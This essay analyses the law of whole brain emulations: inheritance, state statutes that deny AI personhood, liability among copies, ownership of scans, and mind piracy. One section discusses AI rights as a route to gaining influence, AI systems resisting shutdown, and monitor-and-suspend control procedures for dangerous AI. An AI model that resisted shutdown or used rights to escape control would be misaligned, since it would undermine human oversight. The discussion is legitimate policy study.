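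The emulation would get the house only if Anna had planned for it. Otherwise her husband and daughter would inherit. Many legal systems let a child inherit if it was conceived before a death and born after it, but that rule is a poor fit for a scan that nobody has run yet, so Anna would have been wiser to put the house in a trust. The passport question is harder, because people acquire citizenship at birth through their birthplace or their parents, and an emulation has neither in the usual sense. Alexander and Simon worry about stateless AI persons, since a government may prefer to deport a troublesome foreigner rather than hold a hearing.

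**Continuation.** If the emulation is Anna, there is no inheritance to settle, and Muzyka points out that it keeps her debts as well as her fortune. Muzyka argues that somebody with an artificial arm, or an implant that replaces damaged brain tissue, is still the same person, so somebody whose entire brain is artificial should be too. The analogy is strained, because a prosthesis is attached to a patient who survives the operation, and no patient remained after the scan. Muzyka's more cynical argument, that anyone who can afford an emulation can also afford lawyers to prove it is a human being, may be the better prediction. Bostrom and Shulman make the philosophical claim that an emulation can amount to survival, much as waking from a coma does.

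Tirkey (2026) proposes a framework for "continuity-based" legal personhood that keeps human personhood separate from AI systems. Its five principles include continuity of identity and consent directed at the future. The framework also covers digital afterlife services, but an emulation law should treat these separately from emulations, because a loose test of continuity could let a chatbot trained on Anna's diary claim her house.

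Continuation would place burdens on other people. Suppose Anna's pension paid $20,000 a year, she could have expected to live another 17 years, and the fund earns 3% above inflation. Her pension would have cost about $263,000 in today's money. The same pension for an emulation that never dies costs about $667,000, and the fund set its contributions on the assumption that members die. Her husband would still be married to her, even if he did not want to be. Her life insurer would owe nothing. The laboratory would benefit most, because it could not be charged with homicide for a destructive scan if Anna were legally alive. Laboratories would therefore have a strong interest in this rule, even where a poor scan had produced somebody with a noticeably different character. A court would need a standard of fidelity before it gave such an emulation Anna's house, and some way to choose if the laboratory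 started two copies and both claimed it.

The best default is probably to recognise the emulation as a new natural person and let the original sign over property to it in advance. The emulation is then protected against deletion from its first day, and no judge has to rule on whether the original survived as the emulation. A pension fund could offer a policy that covers emulations and charge accordingly. The emulation will probably object, reasonably, to an official record of its own death, but that is less serious than having no protection against deletion.

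### Statutes that already deny personhood to AI

Legislators in twelve American states have introduced bills since 2022 to deny AI legal personhood, to declare it non-conscious, or both, according to *Can AI be conscious in Ohio?*, which summarises a report on the bills. Four have become law, in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. The early bills were mostly a reaction to campaigns for the rights of nature. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) recounts how voters in Everett, Washington, gave legal rights to the Snohomish River and a state representative responded with a bill that lists AI alongside weather and atmospheric gases. Later sponsors have cited religion, child safety and the fear that companies will blame their software for harms. Nobody seems to have had emulations in mind, so whether these laws cover them depends on how each one happens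 to be worded.

Idaho's wording leaves an emulation the most room to argue that it is a person. Under the *Personhood Status* section of the Idaho Statutes, artificial intelligence and "inanimate objects", among other things, "shall not be granted personhood", but the section does not define artificial intelligence. Anna's emulation could argue that the term means systems that engineers design or train, and that nobody designed Anna's brain. It could also argue that Idaho would not be granting personhood, only continuing to recognise a person who has existed since her birth. The second argument works only if the emulation is a continuation of Anna.

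Under Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024), courts and other government bodies "may not grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" eleven kinds of thing. The ban covers the rights of companies as well as those of individuals. The statute defines a human being as "a member of the species classified as Homo sapiens", but it does not define artificial intelligence. The list ends with "any other member of a taxonomic domain that is not a human being", but those domains classify organisms, and a program belongs to none of them. The emulation's case would therefore depend on whether it is "artificial intelligence" or "an inanimate object". The server is inanimate, but the claim concerns the mind running on it, and a judge could plausibly go either way. The Nonhuman Rights Project's *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) challenges the statute as vague and unconstitutional.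 Bills in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri copy Utah's categories and definitions, so they would raise the same question about emulations.

Ohio's House Bill 469, which had not become law by September 2026, would be much harder to escape. *Ohio House Bill 469* quotes the bill's definition of AI, which begins with "any software, machine, or system capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions" and extends to outputs from any kind of computational method. A lawyer might argue that emulation is not simulation, a distinction Zanichelli and colleagues draw, but a program that can do everything Anna's brain did can presumably simulate it too. The Institute for Family Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* reports that the bill would also stop anyone from treating such a system as having "consciousness, self-awareness, or similar traits of living beings", so even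 compelling evidence that the emulation was suffering would make no difference in an Ohio court.

Tennessee's law took effect as a public chapter in April 2026. According to FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025), a "person" in the state's code no longer includes AI, nor "a computer algorithm, a software program, computer hardware, or any type of machine". This excludes emulations, which are software programs by definition. LegiList's *SB 837* (2026) describes a version of the bill that would also have defined "human being" and "natural person", but the summary of the enacted law mentions only "person". The exclusion may therefore be open to argument where the code uses other words.

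AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) points out that laws against AI personhood have little immediate effect, because AI has no rights to lose, and that they mainly stop judges from recognising AI persons on their own initiative. For an emulation that would be a serious loss, since a judge who had listened to Anna's emulation describe her childhood might otherwise stretch an old rule to fit. State laws don't control passports, which are a federal matter, but they mostly do control who can own a house, so an emulation could in principle hold an American passport and be unable to own a house in Tennessee. Elsewhere the question is more open. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) concludes that most legal systems could grant AI legal personality, but that none has to and none should for now. It reasons partly that AI imitates feeling without having it, which is hardest to assume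 of an emulation.

### Rights, control and the off-switch

Two papers from late 2026 disagree about whether any AI should have rights. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) oppose both natural and juristic personhood for AI. They argue that a natural person needs a unified consciousness that lasts over time, includes real pleasure and pain, and belongs to one particular self. They think the architecture of present neural networks makes consciousness unlikely. Even if today's systems were conscious, they argue, it would be the wrong kind of consciousness for natural personhood, and increasingly so as the systems come to work in swarms.

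The same standard applies to emulations, and a good emulation would come closer to meeting it than anything else that runs on a computer. Anna's emulation has one set of memories and one character, and if it feels pain, the pain belongs to that character. Objections to the structure of language models do not apply to it. Hoel, in *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”* (2026), also says that it would be wrong to rule out AI personhood merely because of "silicon". If present systems fall short because of their network design, an emulation avoids the problem, because it copies the brain's design. But some theories, such as integrated information theory, tie consciousness to the physical cause-and-effect structure of the hardware. On those theories, an emulation on ordinary processors would be no better a candidate for consciousness than a chatbot. Bostrom and Shulman reject integrated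 information theory, partly because it separates consciousness from anything a mind does.

Hoel and Aguirre's arguments about control do not depend on how AI works, and most of them apply equally to emulations. Hoel writes that rights are largely freedom from control, so an AI with a few rights would use them to press for more. Delaware is considering a type of company that an AI agent could run alone. It would have the rights that corporations have won over centuries, including the right to spend money on elections. An emulation could use the same kind of company, and with its family supporting it in court, it would be a far more sympathetic campaigner than a chatbot. Copying would multiply its influence, especially if it could vote. But the risk that a first right will lead to others is most alarming if the AI does not deserve those later rights. If emulations do deserve them, refusing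 the first right is also a mistake, and it would harm emulations.

Some of the paper's recommendations would not work for emulations. Hoel and Aguirre want developers to use "qualiaphobic" networks, which have as little capacity for consciousness as possible, so that denying them personhood wrongs nobody. Developers can't build an emulation that way, because its structure has to match a brain's. Hoel and Aguirre also want natural persons to control every AI system. If emulations became natural persons, a company might satisfy that rule with an emulation running on its own servers, which is not what they intend.

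Alexander and Simon respond to a narrower worry, raised by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and others, that AI rights would make it illegal to switch off a dangerous system. They assume that an AI person would have a right to continuity of existence, comparable to a human's right to life. Deleting the system would violate that right, but suspending it would not, provided somebody preserved its state and its weights (the numbers it learned in training). Suspension restricts only its liberty, and courts already allow governments to restrict human liberty through quarantine, involuntary commitment and detention before trial. Courts also generally require the least restrictive measure that achieves the purpose. Since a suspended system can't hurt anyone, deletion would rarely pass that test.

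Their procedure starts with a specialised AI, without personhood, that watches for signs of danger and can temporarily suspend a system. A board of humans and AI persons then reviews the case. The suspended system can appeal, and an agent it chose beforehand represents it. The government must regularly justify continuing the suspension, perhaps by showing that no new technique would fix the problem, because a suspension that never ends is equivalent to deletion. A system that has already done serious harm would face a trial, with a higher burden of proof.

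The distinction between suspending and deleting suits emulations well, because an emulation's state can be saved. Alexander and Simon have to assume only that pausing a mind on its own hardware does not kill it, not that a mind restarted on a different server is the same one. They also argue that an AI with a credible promise of revival has less reason to resist being switched off, and the same would be true of Anna's emulation. AI Frontiers says that nobody yet knows whether legal rights and penalties would improve the behaviour of AI systems. There is much less doubt about a faithful emulation, if Hanson is right that it would respond to incentives as its original did.

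The claim that suspension does almost no harm is less convincing for an emulation. Alexander and Simon compare suspension to dreamless sleep without ageing, and say that a suspended system gives up no future opportunities. But after ten years of suspension, Anna's emulation might wake to find that her husband had died and her daughter was middle-aged. For someone with human attachments, that is closer to a prison sentence than to sleep, and a court should count it when deciding whether suspension is proportionate. Alexander and Simon also suggest retraining as a treatment for dangerous AI, and want courts to scrutinise it closely. Retraining an emulation would mean editing a human personality, and the nearest precedent would be forced brain surgery.

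There is also less reason to watch an emulation. One that runs at human speed is about as dangerous as its original was, and nobody would have put Anna under permanent surveillance by a machine that could make her unconscious. American courts require clear and convincing evidence before they commit a human to an institution. The case for stricter controls is stronger if the emulation runs a thousand times faster or has thousands of copies. Even then, suspension would not address what Hoel and Aguirre fear most, because an emulation that lawfully bought companies and political advertising might never trigger an alarm.

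AIs and emulations differ most in how they would qualify for legal personhood. Alexander and Simon suggest that an AI might have to show reasoning, autonomy, a persistent identity and perhaps consciousness, along with a firm inclination to act morally and an ability to keep promises. Humans face no such test, and even a habitual liar is a person in law. The principle of substrate non-discrimination would make it hard to justify imposing one on Anna's emulation. If the emulation is Anna, the test would be unlawful on Alexander and Simon's account, since a state may not withdraw recognition from a natural person it has already recognised. If the emulation is somebody new, a government could at least argue that it was entitled to require the test.

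## Contracts, debts and crimes when a person has copies

Courts, banks and licensing boards rarely need a theory of personal identity, because each person has one body. A bank can identify a borrower by her face and fingerprints, and a suspect who was in Paris at noon did not rob a shop in Rome at noon. Neither inference holds once people can be copied. Alexander and colleagues, writing about AI, ask which instance of a copied system would be the legal person, and whose obligations would survive if two systems merged. Even if every emulation is a legal person, someone must still decide which of them owes what.

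Suppose Ada, a 40-year-old doctor, has a house worth $600,000, a mortgage of $420,000, a husband and a medical licence. Scanning no longer harms anyone, so she goes home after her scan on Sunday. On Monday a host starts two copies from the scan, Bea and Cleo, who both remember buying the house, getting married and qualifying as a doctor. On Friday Cleo uses Ada's licence number to bill a health insurer $300,000 for treatment that nobody received, and gambles the money away before the insurer notices.

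### Parfit's relation

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit explained much of what makes this case hard. Two stages of a life are psychologically connected when there are direct links between them, such as when the later person remembers what the earlier one did, carries out her intentions, or still has her beliefs and desires. Connectedness comes in degrees, and Parfit calls it strong if there are at least half as many links as nearly everyone has from one day to the next. Psychological continuity is an overlapping chain of strong connections. Ada may remember almost nothing about being five, but she is continuous with that child because each day of her life is strongly connected to the next.

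These definitions allow any number of later people to be continuous with one earlier person. On Monday morning Ada, Bea and Cleo all have the memories and intentions that Ada had on Sunday, so all three are continuous with her. Identity can't branch like this. If Sunday's Ada were the same person as both Bea and Cleo, then Bea and Cleo would be the same person as each other. They can't be, because by Friday only one of them has committed fraud.

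*Replication Ethics* (Kent, 2019) discusses Parfit's own version, in which a machine destroys a traveller and rebuilds him in two places. Parfit concluded that the traveller would be neither of the two people, but that this would be "about as good as ordinary survival", because his relation to each of them contains what matters in survival. If Parfit is right that continuity is what matters, Sunday's Ada has three successors with equally good claims to her rights, and her creditors have three people to pursue.

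Kent, a physicist, is more cautious. Before anyone understood genetics, people could reasonably think that a child's father was the man who acted as its father. Genetics then revealed a further fact that many courts and families now care about. A science of consciousness might likewise give people a reason to identify someone with only one successor, even if several behave identically. This seems a good reason not to write Parfit's theory into statute, though courts will need some rule before such a science exists.

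### Three ways to divide Ada's life

Ada's share of the house, after the mortgage, is worth $180,000. The table shows who gets that money under each of three rules, after the insurer seizes whatever property it can. Cleo gets nothing in every case. The last row assumes that the three women own the house in common.

| Rule | Ada | Bea | Insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original keeps everything | $180,000 | nothing | nothing |
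| Assets and debts are divided | $60,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| The lineage is jointly liable | nothing | nothing | $180,000 |

Letting the original keep everything is the simplest rule, and it changes nothing for the mortgage lender or Ada's husband. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) adopts it as a simplifying assumption in a story about a contract lawyer who keeps her painting, spouse and job while her copy starts from scratch. The rule hurts Bea, who remembers years of mortgage payments but has no home, and who has all of Ada's training but may not treat patients. The insurer loses too, because Cleo never owned anything it could seize. A bank that had financed Ada's medical degree might also lose. Bea and Cleo could retake the licensing exam and compete with Ada for work, which would lower the pay she needs to repay the loan. They would owe nothing for the degree, even though all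 three were using it.

The rule also works only if there is an original. If the scan had killed Ada, nobody would qualify. If she had already been an emulation when her host copied her, "the original" might just mean whichever process the host had labelled first.

Under division, each woman takes $60,000 of the equity and $140,000 of the mortgage, and Ada needs $120,000 to buy out the other two if she wants to stay. The insurer recovers a fifth of its loss. The licence is fairly easy to deal with, since a medical board can issue three licences to three people with the same training. The marriage is harder, because Ada's husband agreed to marry one person, and Parfit accepted that it could be upsetting to find one's lover duplicated. Presumably he stays married to Ada unless everyone involved wants something else. Bea then loses a husband through no fault of her own, and she might reasonably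 ask for something like a divorce settlement.

Dividing property among all copies is dangerous. A thief who stole Ada's scan and started another 97 copies would cut her share from $60,000 to $1,800. Only copies that Ada authorised should have a claim on her property, and the thief should have to support the rest.

She could also cheat her creditors by dividing things unevenly, for instance by taking the house and leaving Cleo the debt. Companies can try the same thing when they split. European company law lets creditors pursue the other successors if the one that took on a debt fails to pay, though countries may cap each successor's liability at the value of the assets it received. A similar rule would work reasonably well for people. Whoever took the house would owe the mortgage, everyone who used the medical degree would owe the student loan, and the others would be liable if they didn't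 pay.

Joint liability suits the insurer best, because the insurer takes the whole $180,000 and can collect the remaining $120,000 from the three women's wages. Ada and Bea lose their home over a fraud that neither of them knew about. Cleo gains, because other people pay most of what she owes.

### Should a lineage answer for its members?

In 1994, Hanson raised the question of which copies to punish, and described joint responsibility in a footnote as "viable, though perhaps not optimal". If the penalty is a fine, copies can insure against each other's crimes. Suppose one copy in a thousand commits a $300,000 fraud each year. The expected cost is $300 per copy per year, which a doctor could easily afford. An insurer would probably charge more, because copies have the same character and whatever tempted Cleo may tempt the others. Hanson also suggested that lenders could lend to a whole family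 of copies, or refuse anyone whose copy had deliberately defaulted.

Joint liability is very attractive to lenders. Suppose each of three copies could repay the debt alone and has a 5% chance of defaulting. If the risks are independent, the chance that all three default is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. If the copies always succeed or fail together, the chance is still 5%. Three copied doctors with the same training and temperament are likely to be somewhere in between.

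*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) expands the footnote into a forecast. Hanson calls all the copies of one human a "clan" and expects clans to be units of liability, finance and politics, because emulations would trust their clans more than people now trust their families or identical twins. He is predicting what would be efficient in a competitive economy, which doesn't show that the arrangement would be fair to Bea, who may never have agreed to it.

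Bostrom and Shulman argue on moral grounds that related AI instances "may have shared collective rights and responsibilities", and give intellectual property and reputation as examples. They reason that the law already holds an old person responsible for what the same person did when young, and that related instances may be more alike than two distant stages of one human life. The point about closeness is correct for emulations. By Friday Bea and Cleo have lived about 14,600 days in common and five apart, and they resemble each other far more than Ada at 60 will resemble Ada at 20.

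But the analogy fits what Ada did before the scan much better than what Cleo did on Friday. Ada at 60 inherits the intentions of Ada at 20 through an unbroken chain, and the thought of prison at 60 can deter her at 20 because she expects to be the one serving the sentence. Bea inherits nothing from Cleo. Both descend from Ada, and Bea learned of the fraud when everyone else did. Punishing Bea would deter Cleo only if Cleo cared what happened to Bea.

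Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) reach a similar conclusion about AI agents in *How to Count AIs*. They argue that a sanction deters only if it falls on the agent that misbehaved, so the law has to be able to tell agents apart. If a Wal-Mart employee goes on a murderous rampage, it may be useful to hold Wal-Mart liable as well, but it would be perverse if the law could punish only Wal-Mart. They propose an "algorithmic corporation", which human owners would set up and AIs would run. It would own property, pay damages and act only through a secure digital certificate. The AIs in charge would have good reason to share the certificate only with AIs they trusted, since the corporation could lose everything if they chose carelessly.

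A lineage could do something similar by choice. If Ada and Bea formed such a body, they could decide on Saturday whether to let Cleo in, and the insurer would know whose assets could be used to pay a bill. Joint liability is much easier to defend when copies have accepted it in return for cheaper credit than when it follows automatically from their shared childhood.

Punishing a whole lineage with anything harsher than a financial penalty becomes absurd when the lineage is large. If each copy has a probability p of committing a serious fraud in a year, the chance that at least one of n copies does so is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one in a thousand, that chance is 0.3% for three copies and 63% for a thousand. A medical board that suspended a whole lineage for one member's fraud would suspend most lineages of a thousand doctors every year.

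### If Ada planned the fraud

Now suppose that Ada decided before the scan that whichever copy woke on the second server would bill the insurer and send her the money. Cleo wakes there on Monday and does so. They don't need to send any incriminating messages, because all three remember the plan.

If the original keeps everything, Cleo has nothing to seize, and Ada keeps both the house and the $300,000 unless somebody traces the payment. Under division, the insurer can take Cleo's $60,000, which is small compared with the $300,000. Only joint liability makes the scheme unprofitable, and that rule no longer seems unfair to Ada. Whichever rule applies, Ada could be convicted under existing law, since people who arrange a crime are usually guilty of it along with those who carry it out. A conspiracy charge would be more difficult, because conspiracy normally requires an agreement between at least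 two people, and on Sunday there was only one. Prosecutors would have to argue that the agreement began on Monday, when the copies woke up already sharing it.

Bea is the difficult case. She remembers deciding to commit the fraud, and if she says nothing and waits for her share, she is as guilty as Ada. If she wakes up appalled and warns the insurer, she has done what courts generally ask of a conspirator who wants to withdraw, and she should go free. The timing of the scan matters because if Ada had thought of the plan on Sunday night, after the scan, neither copy would have known about it, and she would have had to recruit Cleo like anyone else.

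Investigators would have unusually good evidence. Hanson estimates that emulations could afford to save a copy of themselves at least every five minutes of subjective time. *Rules*, the chapter on law in *The Age of Em*, suggests using archived copies from just before an event to infer what somebody knew and intended. A court could start Ada's scan again and ask her about the insurer, but that would create a fourth Ada, who would need somewhere to live and might have a right to silence. Reading the stored data without running the scan would avoid creating her, but nobody knows how to do that.

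The investigators would also have to establish which copy sent the bills, since all three have the same signature, passwords and answers to security questions. A register that gave each copy a new identity number and cryptographic key when it started would make this much easier. Hanson expects emulations to want reliable records of who was copied from whom. The register would also have to prevent evasion. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that if the law punishes an AI agent's ID, somebody can repeat the crime with a new instance under a new ID.

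### Agreements made before copying

Ada could have avoided many of these disputes by deciding on Sunday who would get what. A contract normally needs two parties, so her agreement might have to work more like a will that takes effect when the copies start. Bea and Cleo would remember signing it. On Parfit's view, they are related to the person who signed in the same way Ada is, so they have as much reason as she does to keep to it.

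Hanson's lawyer makes an agreement of this kind. Somebody offers to pay for a copy of her, and she has to decide whether the copy's life would be worth living on the wages it could expect. If the wages are high enough, she might accept even if the copy starts in debt for its own hardware. The lawyer or anyone else could be the lender, and the loan might be more like a joint investment in which both sides share the risk.

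The fairness of such terms depends on what the signer expects to happen to her. If Ada were already an emulation about to be started on three identical servers, she could not favour the one she would become, so she would probably divide things evenly. But the human Ada expects to get up from the scanner and drive home. Unless Parfit's arguments have persuaded her to care about the copies as she does about her own future, she may sign away everything they might want, and the newly made copies will be in no position to object. The law should therefore set a minimum that no earlier agreement can remove. A few months of paid hardware would at least give Bea time to qualify and find work.

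An agreement to be deleted is more troubling. Hanson expects emulations to do most of their work through "spurs", copies that start at the beginning of a working day and retire or end when it finishes, and estimates that spurs would cut costs by a factor of two or three. Suppose Ada agrees on Sunday that Cleo will end on Saturday, and on Saturday Cleo refuses. Countries that allow assisted dying generally require that patients be able to change their minds, and Cleo seems to have just as good a case for that right. Letting spurs refuse would reduce the savings, because somebody would have to keep enough hardware in reserve for those who did, though few would refuse if Hanson is right about how emulations would feel about ending.

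### Punishing one copy

A fine works on Cleo much as it would on anyone with a salary, but prison works less well. A five-year sentence would feel like less than two days at a thousandth of human speed and like 5,000 years at a thousand times human speed, so a judge would have to specify both the calendar time and the speed. Hanson thinks an efficient legal system for emulations might use less prison.

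Pausing Cleo for five years would harm her much less than a long suspension would harm Anna's emulation, which has a family. Cleo has no legal spouse and no home, and she has known her colleagues for less than a week. A pause protects the insurer while it lasts.

How harsh a punishment deletion is depends on how Cleo sees it. If she sees it as most humans would, she is being put to death for fraud. But Hanson's 1994 essay suggests that some emulations would regard it as not much worse than being too drunk to remember a party, since they would lose only their experiences since the last copying. *The Age of Em* predicts that emulations will generally think this way about short-lived copies. A copy who does has little to fear from deletion, and a planner like Ada could choose such a copy for the fraud. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that where minds are willing to sacrifice themselves for a shared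 goal, the law may have to target the group's goals or whoever created the minds. For Ada's scheme, that means taking the money and the house.

To restore an earlier state, the host stops Cleo and starts Sunday's scan in her place. This removes the Cleo who committed the fraud just as deletion would, though it sounds gentler. The woman who wakes did not commit the fraud and has no memory of it, so restoration does not punish her. It might still prevent another fraud if something that happened during the week led to the first one. But if Ada planned the fraud before the scan, the restored copy will remember the plan, and the host would have to go back to a state from before she thought of it. Whoever replaces Cleo should also take on her debt to the insurer. Otherwise anyone could escape bankruptcy by restoring last week's version of herself.

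### Whether deleting one copy is killing

How much is lost by deleting Cleo while Ada and Bea keep running depends on how long the copies have been diverging. One second after they started, it would be nearly right on Parfit's view to say that deleting her kills nobody, because almost everything in her mind would continue in the other two. By Friday, deleting her would erase five days, and after twenty years it would erase a career, friendships and perhaps a second marriage that neither Ada nor Bea remembers. Hanson thinks it unclear whether identity fades gradually or in steps as copies diverge. If it fades gradually, any legal threshold will be somewhat arbitrary.

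A more radical argument is that duplicates are worth less. Kent imagines that Alice and some others, all aged 21, are dying of a disease that has spared their brains. They could be scanned, and someone could then run either N emulations of Alice or one emulation each of N different people. Each emulation would live in a rich virtual world on a sealed computer, never observed from outside. The Alices' programs are deterministic and receive the same inputs, so they all live exactly the same life. Running Alice N times would probably be cheaper, because it needs only one scan. If every life has value V, both options are worth NV, so the cheaper one is better.

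Kent finds that hard to accept and distinguishes two objections. "Replication inferiority" is the view that N identical lives are worth less than N different ones, and "replication futility" is the view that they are worth no more than one. Kent doesn't settle on either but is drawn to the first. He remarks that someone promised an extra year of life would feel muted gratitude at best on hearing that the same year would also run in other computers. If a second identical Alice adds nothing, then a second Alice who differs only in once seeing a slightly different shade of red adds almost nothing.

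Bostrom and Shulman hold that running the same program twice produces twice as much conscious experience, other things being equal. Kent objects to this kind of claim because runs are surprisingly hard to count. If you divided every wire in a computer lengthwise, you could describe it as several computers working in parallel, but it would be odd if that multiplied the experience inside. Someone could also agree that there was twice as much experience and still deny that the second half made the world better.

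If replication futility is true, deleting one of two perfectly synchronised Alices is harmless as long as the other lives on. This does not apply to Cleo, who lives in the same world as Bea but meets different people and has a different future, so deleting her removes decades that nobody else will live. Besides, Kent asks which lives are worth creating, and someone can think a second Alice is not worth creating but still think it wrong to kill her once she exists and wants to go on living. Kent warns against using the argument to rank existing people, and suggests that any sensible measure of similarity would treat two living humans as infinitely far apart.

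The law should probably treat deleting a running copy without its current consent as killing, however many other copies are running. Courts don't reduce a murderer's sentence because the victim has a living identical twin. A judge could perhaps be more lenient if the copies had diverged by only a few seconds, as when a technician starts an emulation twice by mistake and immediately stops one copy. Kent's argument has more force when deciding which emulations to start. A charity with enough hardware for a thousand emulated lives could cheaply fill it with a thousand copies of Ada, but on either of Kent's views it should pay to scan more people instead.

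## Who owns a scan, a running mind and its skills

Nobody can start an emulation without a scan, so disputes about copying people will often begin as disputes about who controls the scan file. Suppose Anna dies in the scanner, and a laboratory runs her scan on a program that its engineers wrote. The resulting mind remembers being Anna. The laboratory then spends $50 million teaching it to design computer chips. The scan, the program, the running mind and the new skill could each have a different owner. Existing law clearly settles only who owns the program, and even that ownership becomes awkward when a person can't exist without the program.

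### The scan

The closest precedent is *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990). John Moore sued after a doctor at UCLA removed his diseased spleen and used its cells to develop a cell line, which the university patented. California's Supreme Court held that Moore had no property claim to the cells, partly because such claims might hold up medical research. He could sue the doctor only for failing to tell him about the research and the money at stake. The decision still stands. In 2023 the estate of Henrietta Lacks, whose cancer cells doctors took without asking in 1951, settled with a company that sold products made from them, but a settlement creates no precedent.

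By the same reasoning, Anna's family would not own her scan, though they might have a claim if the laboratory had hidden its plans from her. The analogy weakens once somebody runs the scan, because Anna's emulation, unlike Moore's cells, could object to what others do with it.

The laboratory's own claim to a scan is limited, especially in the United States. American copyright does not cover facts, and in *Meshwerks v. Toyota* (2008) a federal appeals court refused to protect very accurate digital models of Toyota's cars because the modellers had added nothing original. The same reasoning would apply to an accurate brain scan. European law separately protects databases that required heavy investment, usually for 15 years, but an American laboratory would have to rely mostly on contracts, secrecy and possession of the disks.

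Privacy statutes give the person scanned somewhat more control, although legislators wrote them with headsets and implants in mind. In 2024 Colorado and California added neural data to the sensitive data their privacy laws protect, and Montana and Connecticut passed similar laws in 2025. Colorado requires companies to get consent before they process neural data, while California mainly lets people limit how companies use it. Both states define neural data as information produced by measuring nervous-system activity. That covers recordings from Anna's living brain, but an electron microscope records the structure of dead tissue. The most valuable part of the scan may therefore fall outside the definition. Colorado's wider category of "biological data" includes neural properties, but only where a company uses the data to identify someone. Neither statute clearly lets anyone exercise these rights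 after the person dies.

Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. In 2023 its Supreme Court ordered the American company Emotiv to delete the recordings of Guido Girardi, a former senator who had bought its brain-reading headset and objected to the company keeping them. Deletion is a good remedy for a headset user, but Anna's scan may be the only thing from which anyone could ever revive her, and deleting the data of a running emulation would end it.

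UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, which its member states adopted in November 2025, fits a scan better because it covers data about the structure of the nervous system as well as its activity. But it isn't binding, and like the other measures, it covers information about a person without providing for data that could become a person.

A companion bill in Chile proposed applying organ donation rules to neural data, and those rules seem a better model for scans than ordinary property. The original could name a custodian, who could start an emulation only on the original's terms and could not sell the scan. Once an emulation is running, it should also have a veto over further copies, since they would know its secrets and compete for its work. Ada, Bea and Cleo would then each have a veto over the same file, and Cleo might use hers out of spite. That risk is tolerable,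 because a refusal makes no one who already exists worse off.

### The program

Engineers (or their employers) own the copyright in the code of an emulation program, and may hold patents on its methods. An emulation could lose access to this software if a licence expired or a company failed, and it would then stop running altogether. Something similar happened to Rita Leggett, an Australian with epilepsy, who had an experimental brain implant that warned her of seizures and came to regard it as part of herself. She had to give it up when the manufacturer ran out of money, although she had tried to buy it.

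A licence for a program that runs a person should therefore last as long as the person does, even if the developer goes bankrupt or sells the code. It should also let the emulation move to a rival's program, so developers would have to publish their file formats. They could still charge for the software, but they could no longer raise the price without limit on a customer who can't leave.

### The running mind

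The 1926 Slavery Convention defines slavery as the condition of a person over whom someone exercises any or all of the powers of ownership. Those powers include selling, editing and deleting a mind at will, so if Anna's emulation is a person, nobody may own it. The Thirteenth Amendment to the US Constitution bans slavery but does not specify who can be a slave. When animal-rights campaigners sued SeaWorld on behalf of five orcas, a federal court held in 2012 that the amendment protects only persons. State laws that deny personhood to software could not change the meaning of a federal amendment, but a judge might find them persuasive.

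The amendment also makes an exception for punishment for crime. If Cleo were convicted, a prison that found her labour useful could copy her and put a thousand copies to work, unless the courts required a separate conviction for each copy.

Even under a firm ban on ownership, contracts could produce much the same result. In JURIST's *Law, Artificial Intelligence, And Science Fiction*, the legal scholars João Marinotti and Asaf Lubin (2021) examine the television comedy *Upload*, in which a company called Horizen scans dying people and runs them in a virtual world. Nathan accepts the terms of service on a hospital gurney, giving up his rights to own property, make contracts or go to court. His girlfriend controls his account, including what he wears and eats, and Horizen owns whatever he creates. Horizen's ownership of his work is close to present law. The US Copyright Office registers only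 works by humans, a rule that a federal appeals court upheld in 2025, and a court in Shenzhen gave Tencent the rights to stories written by an AI program the company had made.

JURIST's commentators think California's courts would uphold Horizen's terms. A take-it-or-leave-it contract is unenforceable there only if its content is also grossly one-sided, and a court that didn't regard uploads as persons would not think the terms mistreated anyone. This view seems too pessimistic, because California judges a contract's fairness as of the time it was made, when Nathan was dying but still had all his legal rights. The bigger obstacle is that the uploaded Nathan could not bring the case himself.

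Debt could trap an emulation that has full legal rights. Suppose one owes $1 million for its scan and start-up at 8% interest, earns $150,000 a year, pays its host $60,000 a year and spends nothing else. It has $90,000 left each year, and the first year's interest is $80,000, so it would take about 29 years to clear the debt. If the host raised its annual fee by $10,000, the emulation could pay only the interest and would never clear the debt. A host that is also the lender could keep a worker indefinitely this way without claiming to own it.

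A 1956 United Nations convention bans debt bondage, which includes pledging one's labour for a debt when the reasonable value of the work does not go towards paying it off. This ban would cover the crudest schemes to bind emulations through debt. Emulations would also need bankruptcy courts that could cancel their debts but not seize the hardware they run on.

### Stolen minds

Someone who pirates an emulation and runs it creates a prisoner, whereas pirating a film harms nobody but the owner, who still has the film. Sandberg warned of bootlegged minds in a talk that Gizmodo reported, and Bostrom and Shulman argue that such piracy can be "tantamount to kidnapping and human trafficking".

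Trafficking fits this crime better than kidnapping does. Kidnapping usually means taking somebody away, but the person whom the thief copied is still at home. The United Nations definition of trafficking includes "harbouring" people by coercion in order to exploit them, which the thief does from the moment the copy wakes. A thief who has copied a scan but not run it has not yet imprisoned anyone. The law should still punish the copying severely, because if someone runs the scan later, the police might never find the server.

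Piracy also harms people the thief never contacts. Bostrom and Shulman point out that a set of copies may earn their living from the intellectual property they embody, and that one theft could cost a state much of its wealth. American courts can order the destruction of pirated copies, but applying that standard remedy to emulations would kill the victims. The police also can't return a rescued copy to an owner as they would a stolen painting. It needs a home and an income, and it will go on competing for work with the people it came from.

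### Skills and improvements

The laboratory that spent $50 million on Anna's training wants its money back. Suppose each trained copy earns $20,000 a year more than an untrained one. With 1,000 copies, the extra earnings would cover the cost in two and a half years. But if anyone may start more trained copies, competition will push their pay down towards the cost of hardware, and the extra $20,000 will disappear. Shulman pointed out in 2010 that whoever improves an emulation captures little of the benefit if the improved emulation reproduces freely, so few people will pay for improvements.

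Employers of human workers face a milder version of this problem, because a trained worker can quit. Some make staff repay training costs if they leave, a practice that California largely banned from 2026. An emulation that left could take away a million workers' worth of skill rather than one, because it can be copied.

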